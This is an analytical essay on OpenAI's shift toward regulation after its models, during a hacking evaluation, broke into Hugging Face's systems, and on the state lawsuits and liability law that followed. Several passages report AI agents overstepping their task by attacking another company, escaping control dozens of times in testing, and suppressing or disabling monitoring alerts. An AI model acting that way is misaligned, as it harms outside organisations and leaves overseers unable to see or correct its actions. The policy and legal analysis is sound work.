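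This argument has limits, even for OpenAI. The company could have tested long simulated conversations before any user died, and parental controls were already common on phones, games consoles and video services. OpenAI launched its own within five weeks of the lawsuit, though it had probably started work on them earlier. The argument is weakest for xAI, which did not need to see millions of sexualised images to know that people would use its tool to undress strangers in photographs if the tool allowed it.

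## OpenAI's reversal on regulation after the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI responded to families' lawsuits over ChatGPT by changing its product. After one of its own internal tests went wrong in July 2026, it also asked lawmakers to regulate it more strictly. The models being tested had gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The test was meant to measure how well the models could hack, but nobody had asked them to attack another company.

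### Who disclosed the intrusion

Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI said that its models were responsible. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI made the connection only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents days later.

No law required OpenAI to admit its part in the intrusion. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 did not apply because the intrusion neither injured anyone nor caused a catastrophe, and because the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

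The first reason is stronger. The rule about models that deceive their developers excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply. But the state would still have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

Even a reportable incident would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. California does require hacked companies to disclose data breaches, so a company may have to tell the public when a model breaks into its systems, while the model's developer does not.

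### OpenAI's position before the intrusion

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the vetoed forerunner of SB 53, arguing that it would chill the AI economy. In August 2025, while SB 53 was pending, the company wrote to the governor, asking California to treat developers as compliant with state law if they had joined the European code or made agreements with the federal government's AI testing centre (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI (2025) introduced the letter by warning that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety." The company supported SB 53 only after the governor had signed it.

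OpenAI's position softened well before July 2026. The company backed New York's RAISE Act and then the Illinois law, including its independent audits. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) describes a plan by Chris Lehane, the company's chief lobbyist, to win compatible laws in enough states to create a national standard while Congress is deadlocked. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism". Nathan Calvin of Encode, usually a critic of OpenAI, said he was pleasantly surprised that it had endorsed audits.

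On 15 July, the day before Hugging Face's announcement, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) said that state laws should have three things in common: published safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. Lehane warned that going further risked "policy creep". He also said states should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, which he thought federal experts would do better.

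OpenAI had therefore already dropped much of its opposition to state regulation before the intrusion. It wanted the states to have similar rules both before and after the intrusion, but afterward it also began asking for more rules.

### What OpenAI asked for afterwards

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behavior that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information. The Next Web describes OpenAI as the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law.

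OpenAI also wants developers to give prompt written notice to any organization whose protected systems their models enter without authorization. That duty would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, but Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. The monitoring requirement is the more important part of the request, because a developer can report only the intrusions it detects.

On 9 September, Lehane (2026) endorsed four more California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, after all four had passed the legislature. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the governor signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405.

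| Proposal | What it would do | Who would have to comply | Status on 9 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Set criteria for designating independent organizations that assess AI | Organizations seeking the designation | Signed |
| AB 1405 | Create a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bar unregistered ones from audits needed for compliance with state law | Auditors | Signed |
| SB 1119 | Require age checks, risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls for companion chatbots | Chatbot companies, including OpenAI | Passed by the legislature and on its way to the governor |
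| AB 1864 | Require screening under federal standards to make AI-assisted biological attacks harder | Companies that make synthetic genes or the equipment for making them | Passed by the legislature and on its way to the governor |
| Extension of SB 53 | Require monitoring and stronger cybersecurity while models are in training or evaluation | Frontier developers, including OpenAI | Requested in the last days of the session; not among the bills OpenAI listed as passed |

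The endorsements did little to help the bills, since the legislature had finished its work before OpenAI's announcement on 9 September. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) dates the governor's signature to the same day, while Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) puts it a day earlier.

The four bills also committed OpenAI to little. SB 813 and AB 1405 mainly regulate auditors, and AB 1864 regulates the gene-synthesis industry. Only SB 1119 would put substantial new duties on OpenAI, and the company had already introduced parental controls and age prediction. But some software companies objected to the auditing bills. Xinhua reports that their trade association, the Business Software Alliance, feared that California would create a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing.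 OpenAI had made a similar complaint about SB 53 a year earlier.

Lehane's main request was for Congress to set mandatory national rules before it adjourned. The rules would be based on what models can do and would include common tests, independent assessments, incident reports and stronger cybersecurity. He also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

Six days later, OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company had supported a federal audit mandate. By mid-November, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI bill.

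### Why OpenAI changed its position

OpenAI says it changed its position because it saw new evidence of risk. Lehane wrote that the company had reconsidered some of the California bills because of the recent jump in capabilities. If this is right, we would expect OpenAI's requests to address the danger it had discovered, and we would expect it to take similar precautions without waiting for a law.

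The record fits both predictions. The request to extend SB 53 addresses the period before release, when the intrusion happened. Calvin found OpenAI's professed support for SB 53 "a little funny" but welcomed the request because policymakers are not used to the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release. By September OpenAI had also isolated its research systems more strictly, widened its monitoring of models in training and testing, and paused some training.

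But OpenAI had some of the evidence earlier. Not For Private Gain, citing the company's account, reports that staff noticed unexpected behaviour by its AI agents in May. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Less than three weeks later, Lehane was warning states about policy creep. He may not have known what the engineers had seen, or they may not have understood it. If neither was the case, public exposure of the problem probably changed OpenAI's position more than the evidence did.

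A company trying to repair its reputation would make public requests soon after the embarrassment, and would prefer ones that put little burden on it. OpenAI's timing fits this pattern well. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose intrusions by their agents, and OpenAI made its own request 18 days later. By then the legislative session was nearly over, so OpenAI could ask for an amendment with little chance of having to comply with it soon. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider, whom The Next Web cites, suggests more cynically that OpenAI gets to advertise how capable its unreleased models are and then take credit for slowing them down.

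Concern for its reputation does not fully explain OpenAI's reversal. The company endorsed the Illinois audits before the intrusion. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also quotes it as saying that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." A company interested only in appearances could have spent less, although OpenAI also needed better containment to keep testing its models.

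The third possible motive is raising rivals' costs. If this was the aim, we would expect OpenAI to favour rules that it already meets and its competitors don't. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposed rules could create a "moat" around established companies, because small developers would struggle to pay for the staff and monitoring. He added that the rules might still be necessary.

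OpenAI's proposal does not appear to protect it from smaller competitors. SB 53's revenue threshold already spares small developers most of its duties, and Lehane wanted federal rules to exempt them too. Small companies would bear the cost only if legislators later lowered the threshold.

The theory is more plausible for large rivals that spend less on safety. The Next Web mentions a Google DeepMind employee who doubted that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily. If xAI had to monitor its models in training as OpenAI now does, it would lose some of the advantage it gets from skipping that work. But OpenAI would make the same request if it were sincerely concerned about safety.

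OpenAI may also prefer following rules set in advance to facing lawsuits afterwards. In April it supported a state bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm. Its representative, testifying for the bill, called for a unified federal framework, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. In his July post, Lehane called for federal law to focus on preventing harm "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward." This preference predates the intrusion and is consistent with all three explanations.

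The evidence of risk probably explains why OpenAI spent so much on new safeguards, and the damage to its reputation probably explains why it went to legislators when it did. The evidence that it wanted to raise rivals' costs is weaker. The state must revisit SB 53 every year, so OpenAI's lobbying in 2027 will be a better test of its motives. If it lobbies hard for its amendment then, when the amendment could pass and the publicity has faded, reputation will be a less convincing explanation.

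### What OpenAI had already promised California and Delaware

Nine months before the intrusion, OpenAI had given two states a say in how it makes safety decisions. A nonprofit had always controlled OpenAI, which in 2025 wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charitable assets in the state, agreed not to object in return for the promises in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware's attorney general obtained nearly identical terms, according to Not For Private Gain.

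Two of the promises matter most here:

- On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the financial interests of stockholders.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model even if its measured risk is within the limits for release.

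The committee can therefore stop a model even if it passes every test in OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also has much less control over this agreement than over the framework, which it can rewrite alone. It needs Bonta's written consent to terminate the agreement, and the San Francisco Superior Court decides any dispute about its meaning.

The intrusion was a difficult test of these promises because it happened during an evaluation rather than after a release. The committee could probably still have intervened, because its oversight covers "model development and deployment" and it can require precautions other than halting releases. But it would have needed to know there was a problem, and Not For Private Gain says it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the group found no public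 evidence that it has its own staff. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the company's investigation.

The promise to consider only the mission is harder to enforce because it applies to directors, while employees seem to have made most of the decisions about the test. If an engineer kept an evaluation running to avoid a delay, Bonta could not easily show that the board had put profit ahead of safety. He would have a better case if the directors knew about the warning signs and let the work continue for commercial reasons.

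Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 provisions of the agreements in September. It rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with three, including the mission-only rule, but found no clear breach. The group had called the restructuring "a major loss for the public", so it had no reason to be lenient, but it lacked access to board records and several contracts, where a breach would most likely show.

### The state investigations

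States were already investigating OpenAI when the intrusion happened. Florida had sued the company over ChatGPT, and ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* reports a separate inquiry led by New York, Colorado and other states.

The intrusion led to new inquiries. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office). On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena, which legally requires the company to respond.

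California opened a formal investigation in September and served its own subpoena at the end of the month (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) reports Attorney General Bonta saying that his office was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) names two legal grounds, public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, neither of which was written for AI. Because of the gap in SB 53, OpenAI did not have to report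 the intrusion, but the state could still sue over it.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes a statement in which he described the intrusion as "only one of 80 known incidents".

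OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents, so the complaint about who got sued is fair, but it is a weaker defence of OpenAI's conduct because a common failure can still be dangerous. Not For Private Gain describes OpenAI's incident as arguably the most serious of those disclosed.

OpenAI also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July. Some of these disclosures have become evidence against it. Boone notes that Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that AI agents inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. Other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer. That is an argument for requiring such disclosures, as Hugging Face's chief executive and then OpenAI had asked, because a careful company would no longer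 be at a disadvantage for making them.

### What OpenAI controlled before and after

| | Before the intrusion | After the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Text of its safety framework | OpenAI wrote and revised it | OpenAI still does, but California has asked a court to order changes in its practices |
| Political agenda | OpenAI promoted a short list of common state rules | Hugging Face, state lawmakers and attorneys general made demands, and OpenAI added its own |
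| Timetable | OpenAI decided when to disclose problems in its tests | Hugging Face disclosed first; subpoenas and a lawsuit then set deadlines |
| Investigators | Mainly OpenAI's staff, under the committee's oversight | Also two outside research groups, Alabama and California |

OpenAI kept most of its control over the text of its safety commitments. No outsider has to approve the new version of its Preparedness Framework. Its legal framework largely applies to models it has released to outsiders. Extending SB 53 to models in training would probably force the company to write more about its internal testing, but OpenAI would still choose much of the wording.

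OpenAI lost more control over the agenda. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in early September the lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois laws called on AI companies to negotiate a common pace of development and let third parties verify it. Within a week Lehane called for shared standards on slowing or stopping. OpenAI may have already planned this, since its chief scientist had recently urged "extreme caution" about the rise of machine intelligence. But in July it had been telling states which subjects not to regulate, and by September it was responding to proposals that went well beyond its list.

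OpenAI had less control over timing once Hugging Face published its announcement. It could still choose when to explain its part, but waiting would have been risky once law enforcement had a report of the attack. It also chose when to publish its technical report, which came out on 26 August, two days after Alabama announced its subpoena. By then, officials could set deadlines for OpenAI to hand over documents.

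The biggest change was in who investigated OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, published an independent investigation on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Unlike those groups, state investigators can compel a company to hand over evidence and can take it to court. If California wins, a judge could tell OpenAI how to test its models, which SB 53 leaves largely to the company.

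## How the timing of a commitment affects liability for harm

Negligence means causing harm through carelessness. California's lawsuit does not accuse OpenAI of it, but people and companies harmed by an AI system are more likely to claim it. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that lawsuits over AI agents that break into other companies' systems would most likely depend on whether there was negligence. A court judges carelessness by what a company knew and could have done before the harm, so the date of a safety commitment can determine whether the commitment helps the company or whoever is suing it.

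### What a plaintiff has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements under US law. The company must have owed the plaintiff a duty of care. It must have breached that duty by falling below the standard of care, the level of caution a court expects of a reasonable company. The breach must have caused the harm, and the harm must be of a kind the law compensates.

A plaintiff with strong evidence of carelessness can still lose on another element of negligence. If a developer skipped a safety test that would not have detected the problem, skipping it did not cause the harm. In California, a business that has lost only money often can't recover for negligence. The state's supreme court applied that rule in 2019 to businesses near a natural gas leak. A company that paid to investigate an AI agent's intrusion, but suffered no damage to its property, might face the same obstacle.

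The best-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of the loss it would prevent, multiplied by the size of that loss. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and would remove a 1% chance of a $500 million loss. The expected loss is $5 million, which is more than the safeguard costs, so a company that leaves it out is negligent under this test.

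The answer depends heavily on the probability. If the safeguard would remove only a 0.3% chance of the same loss, it would save $1.5 million on average, and the company could reasonably do without it. The safeguard breaks even at 0.4%. Nobody can estimate a new AI risk that precisely, and juries rarely do the calculation. In practice, lawyers argue about whether the company should have taken the risk seriously and whether it could have reduced it affordably.

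### What a published framework can prove

A plaintiff can use a developer's safety framework to show both that the harm was foreseeable and that the developer could have taken precautions. For example, a developer might warn in its framework that a model good at hacking could damage other companies, and promise to test such models only on machines with no internet access. If a model then escapes from a connected machine, the developer can hardly claim that nobody foresaw the danger or that isolation was impossible.

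California is already using OpenAI's statements in this way. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and notes that OpenAI had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It also accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed for a man who survived a suicide attempt, similarly uses a remark by Sam Altman, who acknowledged that many people use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach and said "we haven't figured that out yet."

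Monitoring can also give a company knowledge that a plaintiff later uses against it. In *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), an anonymous plaintiff accuses OpenAI of negligent entrustment, which is supplying something to a person who the supplier knows, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously. A developer that detects a dangerous user and does nothing is more exposed to this claim than one that had no warning.

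But a company gains only limited protection by staying silent. The law holds it responsible for what it knew and what it should have known, and a plaintiff can use research, competitors' warnings and earlier accidents to show what it should have known. Plaintiffs can also demand unpublished documents. In August 2026, state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026). Forkast reports that the demand covered safety policies and testing procedures.

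A framework can help the company too, if the company followed it. A plan written before the accident is more believable evidence of care than an explanation written afterwards. It can also help the company avoid punitive damages, which California allows when a defendant consciously disregarded other people's safety. A written warning that the company ignored can be evidence of that disregard.

### Whether one company can raise the standard for others

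In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T. J. Hooper*, lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed the weather forecasts. Other tugs had taken shelter, partly because of a forecast. Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owner of the two tugs liable. He wrote that an industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices." Since then, courts have generally treated common practice as evidence of due care, but not as conclusive proof.

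One company's early commitment can therefore raise the standard for others, but not automatically. It shows that the company thought the precaution worthwhile and, if the company carried it out, that the precaution was possible. A competitor can still argue that the safeguard was unproven or that only a very rich company could afford it. Radios were cheap and reliable by 1928, but constant monitoring of every model in training is so far neither, and a court might not expect it of a small developer.

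Several frontier AI companies have adopted safety frameworks. California's legislature called these frameworks an industry best practice, and a plaintiff could cite that finding against a frontier developer that had none. The plaintiff would find it much harder to prove an industry custom about what the frameworks contain, because companies set different thresholds and promise different safeguards.

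Companies can also lower the standard set by industry custom. Once several developers have weakened their promises to pause, a defendant can say that nobody in the industry makes an unconditional one. Under *T. J. Hooper*, that would not settle the case, but it would help the defendant. Litigants can still use Anthropic's old policy as evidence that the company once considered a pause appropriate. They can also use its later reasons for thinking that no company should have to pause alone.

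In a negligence case, OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out for a common problem would be an argument from custom, which could help or hurt the company. If every lab has trouble containing its models, containment may be harder than outsiders think. But Independent Tribune notes that breaches become easier to foresee as they become more frequent, and *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing.

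### Companies that break their own rules

In *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway* (1898), Minnesota's supreme court would not let an injured man use a streetcar company's rulebook against it. The court feared that allowing this would leave companies with more careful rules worse off. Most American courts now let jurors see a company's internal rules, though they don't treat breaking one as automatic proof of negligence.

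Indiana's supreme court explained the distinction in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), after a customer slipped on a puddle. The trial judge had told jurors that the store's safety rules showed what Wal-Mart itself considered ordinary care. The supreme court ordered a new trial because a company may choose rules stricter than ordinary care. New York courts protect companies further by not accepting a breach as evidence of negligence if the rule demanded more than reasonable care. California's supreme court allowed safety rules as evidence in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), so an AI developer sued there should expect jurors to see its safety framework.

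Under this approach, a developer that promised quarterly tests would not be negligent just because it finished one three days late. The jury would have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have tested sooner. The company's defense is also stronger if it made clear from the start that the promise went beyond ordinary care. Anthropic can argue this better with its separate voluntary policy than it could with a single document.

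SB 53 could make some broken promises more serious, because a large developer that violates the safety framework the law requires also violates the law. California courts presume negligence when a defendant breaks a law and causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. Tech Justice Law argues, in a claim based on medical licensing laws, that this presumption can apply even if only officials can enforce the statute. A victim of a catastrophe could make the same argument about SB 53. Someone harmed by an ordinary chatbot conversation probably couldn't, because SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk.

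One of the licensing provisions that the Lines complaint relies on took effect in January 2026, but Lines was injured in 2025. A plaintiff will have trouble using a statute to set the standard of care for conduct that occurred before the statute took effect.

### When a volunteer takes on a duty

A company usually has no duty to protect strangers from dangers it did not create, but it can acquire one by volunteering to protect them. Courts often follow two sections of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law by the American Law Institute. Under section 323, someone who undertakes to provide a service needed for another person's protection must do it with reasonable care. Section 324A extends this duty to third parties.

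The volunteer is liable only for physical harm, and only under certain conditions. Under either section, the volunteer can be liable if their carelessness increased the risk or if the harm resulted from reliance on the service. Section 324A also allows liability if the volunteer took over a duty that someone else owed to the victim.

Suppose a mother links her ChatGPT account to her son's because OpenAI offers to alert parents to signs of acute distress. She stops checking his phone, OpenAI carelessly fails to alert her, and he is hurt. She has a good argument that the harm resulted from her reliance on the alerts. If she had never heard of them, she would find it much harder to show that OpenAI's failure left her son worse off than if the alerts had never existed.

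California's supreme court made a similar distinction in *Paz v. State of California* (2000), after a collision at an intersection where a promised traffic signal had not yet been installed. The court held that those responsible for the signal were not liable as volunteers, because the delay had not made the intersection more dangerous.

Most public promises about catastrophic risk are hard to enforce through the volunteer rule. A person harmed in a biological attack has probably never read the developer's framework, and missing a promised test leaves the risk no higher than if the developer had promised nothing. But a business customer's reliance on a promise could be enough. If a hospital skipped its own checks because a developer promised to test a model for dangerous medical advice, an injured patient could bring a claim under section 324A without having known about the promise.

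Lawyers for Lines have applied the theory to an individual. They allege that Altman personally took over OpenAI's safety preparations for GPT-4o and cut months of testing to a week, which increased the risk to users. If a court accepts the theory, executives may hesitate to take charge of safety. But an executive who made the testing more thorough would have little to fear, because the complaint criticizes Altman for taking over and then cutting the work short.

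The objection that the rule punishes volunteers is therefore only partly right. The rule does discourage vague public assurances, because a company that promises nothing has no undertaking to break. But the reliance condition addresses a real harm, since a parent who trusts a service that doesn't work may be worse off than one who never had it. A company can also limit its liability by saying clearly what the service can't do.

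### Safeguards added after an injury

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence gives companies more protection for safeguards they add after an injury than for those they added before it. If a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the plaintiff can't use that measure to prove negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code similarly excludes later measures as proof of negligence or culpable conduct. Lawmakers did not want companies to leave a danger in place for fear that fixing it would look like an admission of fault.

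Neither rule protects a safeguard or promise that came before the injury. Two of the suits against OpenAI show how the same measure can come before the injury in one case and after it in another.

| OpenAI's safeguard | As evidence of negligence in the death of Adam Raine, April 2025 | As evidence of negligence in the death of Mathias Habib, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training against self-harm instructions, from early 2023 | Allowed | Allowed |
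| Parental controls, September 2025 | Generally excluded | Allowed |
| Age prediction, January 2026 | Generally excluded | Allowed |
| ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Generally excluded | Generally excluded |

OpenAI introduced a safeguard in response to one death, and both sides can use it as evidence in the Habib family's lawsuit over a later one. The family can argue that by January 2026 OpenAI knew teenagers needed extra protection and had a way to identify them. OpenAI can argue that the safeguard shows it was being careful.

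Exceptions to the federal rule let a plaintiff use a later measure to show who controlled a product, to challenge a witness's credibility, or to show that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it. If OpenAI told a jury that it couldn't have alerted parents in April 2025, the family could respond that the company launched alerts that September. Many federal courts also admit a company's own investigation of an accident as evidence, because they distinguish finding the cause from fixing it.

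California has an even larger exception. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), its supreme court held that section 1151 doesn't apply to strict product liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. The court doubted that a mass producer would leave a defect in place and risk many more lawsuits. The families suing OpenAI in California plead strict liability as well as negligence, so jurors may hear about the parental controls.

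### Does the law reward waiting?

Early safety commitments can become evidence of negligence, while safeguards added after an accident usually can't, which may give a company a reason to wait. Whether waiting leaves it better off depends partly on how much a safeguard reduces the chance of an accident and how much a broken promise increases the chance of losing a lawsuit. For example, suppose the $2 million safeguard discussed earlier reduces the chance of a $500 million accident from 1.2% to 0.2%. Suppose also that a company loses 50% of the lawsuits that follow an accident if it has published nothing, and 80% if it has broken a published promise. These chances are invented for illustration.

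| What the company does | Chance of an accident | Chance of losing the lawsuit | Expected cost, including the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises nothing and does nothing | 1.2% | 50% | $3.0 million |
| Promises the safeguard but doesn't add it | 1.2% | 80% | $4.8 million |
| Adds the safeguard without publishing a promise | 0.2% | 50% | $2.5 million |
| Keeps its promise, and the jury holds the promise against it | 0.2% | 80% | $2.8 million |
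| Keeps its promise, and the jury sees it as evidence of care | 0.2% | 30% | $2.3 million |

A company does worst if it promises a safeguard and doesn't add it. Waiting to add the safeguard costs more than adding it, even if the jury holds the promise against the company. Rule 407 keeps the eventual fix out of evidence in the first trial, but the company still has to pay for accidents it could have prevented.

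The law gives a company much less reason to publish the promise. Adding the safeguard quietly costs $2.5 million, which is between the two possible costs for a company that publishes the promise and keeps it. A lawyer who can't predict how a jury will react may reasonably advise the company to add the safeguard and say little about it. The company would be just as safe, but its competitors and the public would learn less from it.

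### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face intrusion

On 29 September 2026 a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI over the intrusion. The suit mainly alleges computer crime rather than negligence. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of violating a California statute by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing others to do so. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes the suit as an attempt to prevent a repeat. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

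LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026. It bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain available. OpenAI could still argue that it did not know what its agents were doing, since it says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

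OpenAI's earlier documents therefore matter mainly as evidence of what it knew. A general warning that models might someday escape is weak evidence that the company knew these agents were inside another company's systems. Internal alerts from the weeks before the attack would be much stronger evidence. LASST may also have trouble showing that it can sue, because the statute's own provision for civil suits covers the owners or lessees of the computers or data involved.

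A negligence claim by Hugging Face would avoid the dispute over knowledge, since the company would only have to show that OpenAI should have foreseen and prevented the attack. But the company would still have to prove a kind of loss that California law compensates. Its chief executive has said he has no plans to sue.

California's complaint relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, which let the state seek changes in OpenAI's conduct without proving that a particular victim lost money. Stanciuc reports that the state also wants fines of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI's past assurances are relevant to the claim that it misled people, and its warnings help show that it understood the danger.

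### Rulings on chatbots

Plaintiffs in chatbot cases usually make several claims at once. McGuireWoods (2025) counts nine in a suit by the parents of a man named Shamblin. The most informative early ruling came in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida allowed negligence and product liability claims to proceed. She found that the company could owe users a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

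George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains that this label matters because plaintiffs can use a well-developed body of product liability law if a chatbot is a product. Under strict liability, a company can't win just by showing that it followed a sensible safety policy. But adopting a safeguard early can still help the company, because the safeguard may have prevented the injury or made the design less dangerous.

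The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the case settled before a jury could test them. So the case doesn't show how much weight a jury would give to an early commitment, or to Character.AI's later ban on open-ended chat for minors. Rule 407 would probably have kept evidence of the ban out of a federal trial, but a jury in a California state court might have heard it.

Some critics want strict liability for developing advanced AI, not just for selling it. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues that advanced AI's risks to digital infrastructure can't be fully removed. American courts already hold companies liable for harm from some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, even if the companies were careful. If courts treated testing AI models that can hack this way, a developer's published safety framework could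 no longer be used as evidence of whether it had been careless. Developers would have less reason to keep their safety plans private, but they would have to pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented.

### Limiting liability for companies that commit early

Legislators could also encourage early commitments by offering a safe harbour, which protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets a stated standard. The original version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private organizations certify AI models and given the developers of certified models a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. The version that became law in 2026 instead sets criteria for designating assessors.

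The original bill would have usefully given companies a reason to accept outside checks before an accident. They would also have known in advance which precautions were enough, whereas a jury decides this only afterwards. But a complete defence removes the reason to take any precaution the certificate doesn't require. Suppose the $2 million safeguard isn't on the certifier's list. A fully liable company would add it to avoid an expected loss of $5 million. A company with complete protection saves nothing by adding it, and the victims bear the $500 million loss if the accident happens.

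A weaker safe harbour could keep part of the incentive. If certification only created a presumption that the company was careful, a plaintiff could still win with enough evidence. The company would have reason to add the safeguard, which costs $2 million, as long as it expected to lose more than 40% of such cases, because 40% of $5 million is $2 million. Certifiers would also need to resist pressure from developers, who could otherwise choose whichever organization required the least.

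Other proposals reward disclosure. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about their models. Disclosure can help a doctor choose a tool, but a developer could publish accurate information about an unsafe model.

Cybersecurity law offers two models. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against certain data breach claims if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, and they must update the programme when the framework changes. Connecticut's version protects businesses only from punitive damages. The Connecticut approach fits AI better, because it rewards a company for preparing early while still letting victims recover their losses.

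As a narrower reform, legislators could bar plaintiffs from using a company's voluntary promise to prove that the law required the promised precaution, while still letting them use it to show what the company knew. Companies would then have less reason to keep their good practices secret. But jurors who hear the promise as evidence of what the company knew may find it hard to ignore when deciding whether the precaution was required.

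### What insurers can and can't do

An insurer can give a company a reason to commit early without any change in the law. An insurer that covers the whole $500 million loss should charge at least $5 million less once the company removes the 1% risk. The $2 million safeguard would then pay for itself in the first year. The insurer has to be able to verify the safeguard, so companies with clear frameworks and independent audits should get the discount more easily.

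Many insurers have instead tried to avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. Insurers have few past losses to base prices on. They also fear that one flaw in a widely used model could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once, whereas house fires mostly happen independently.

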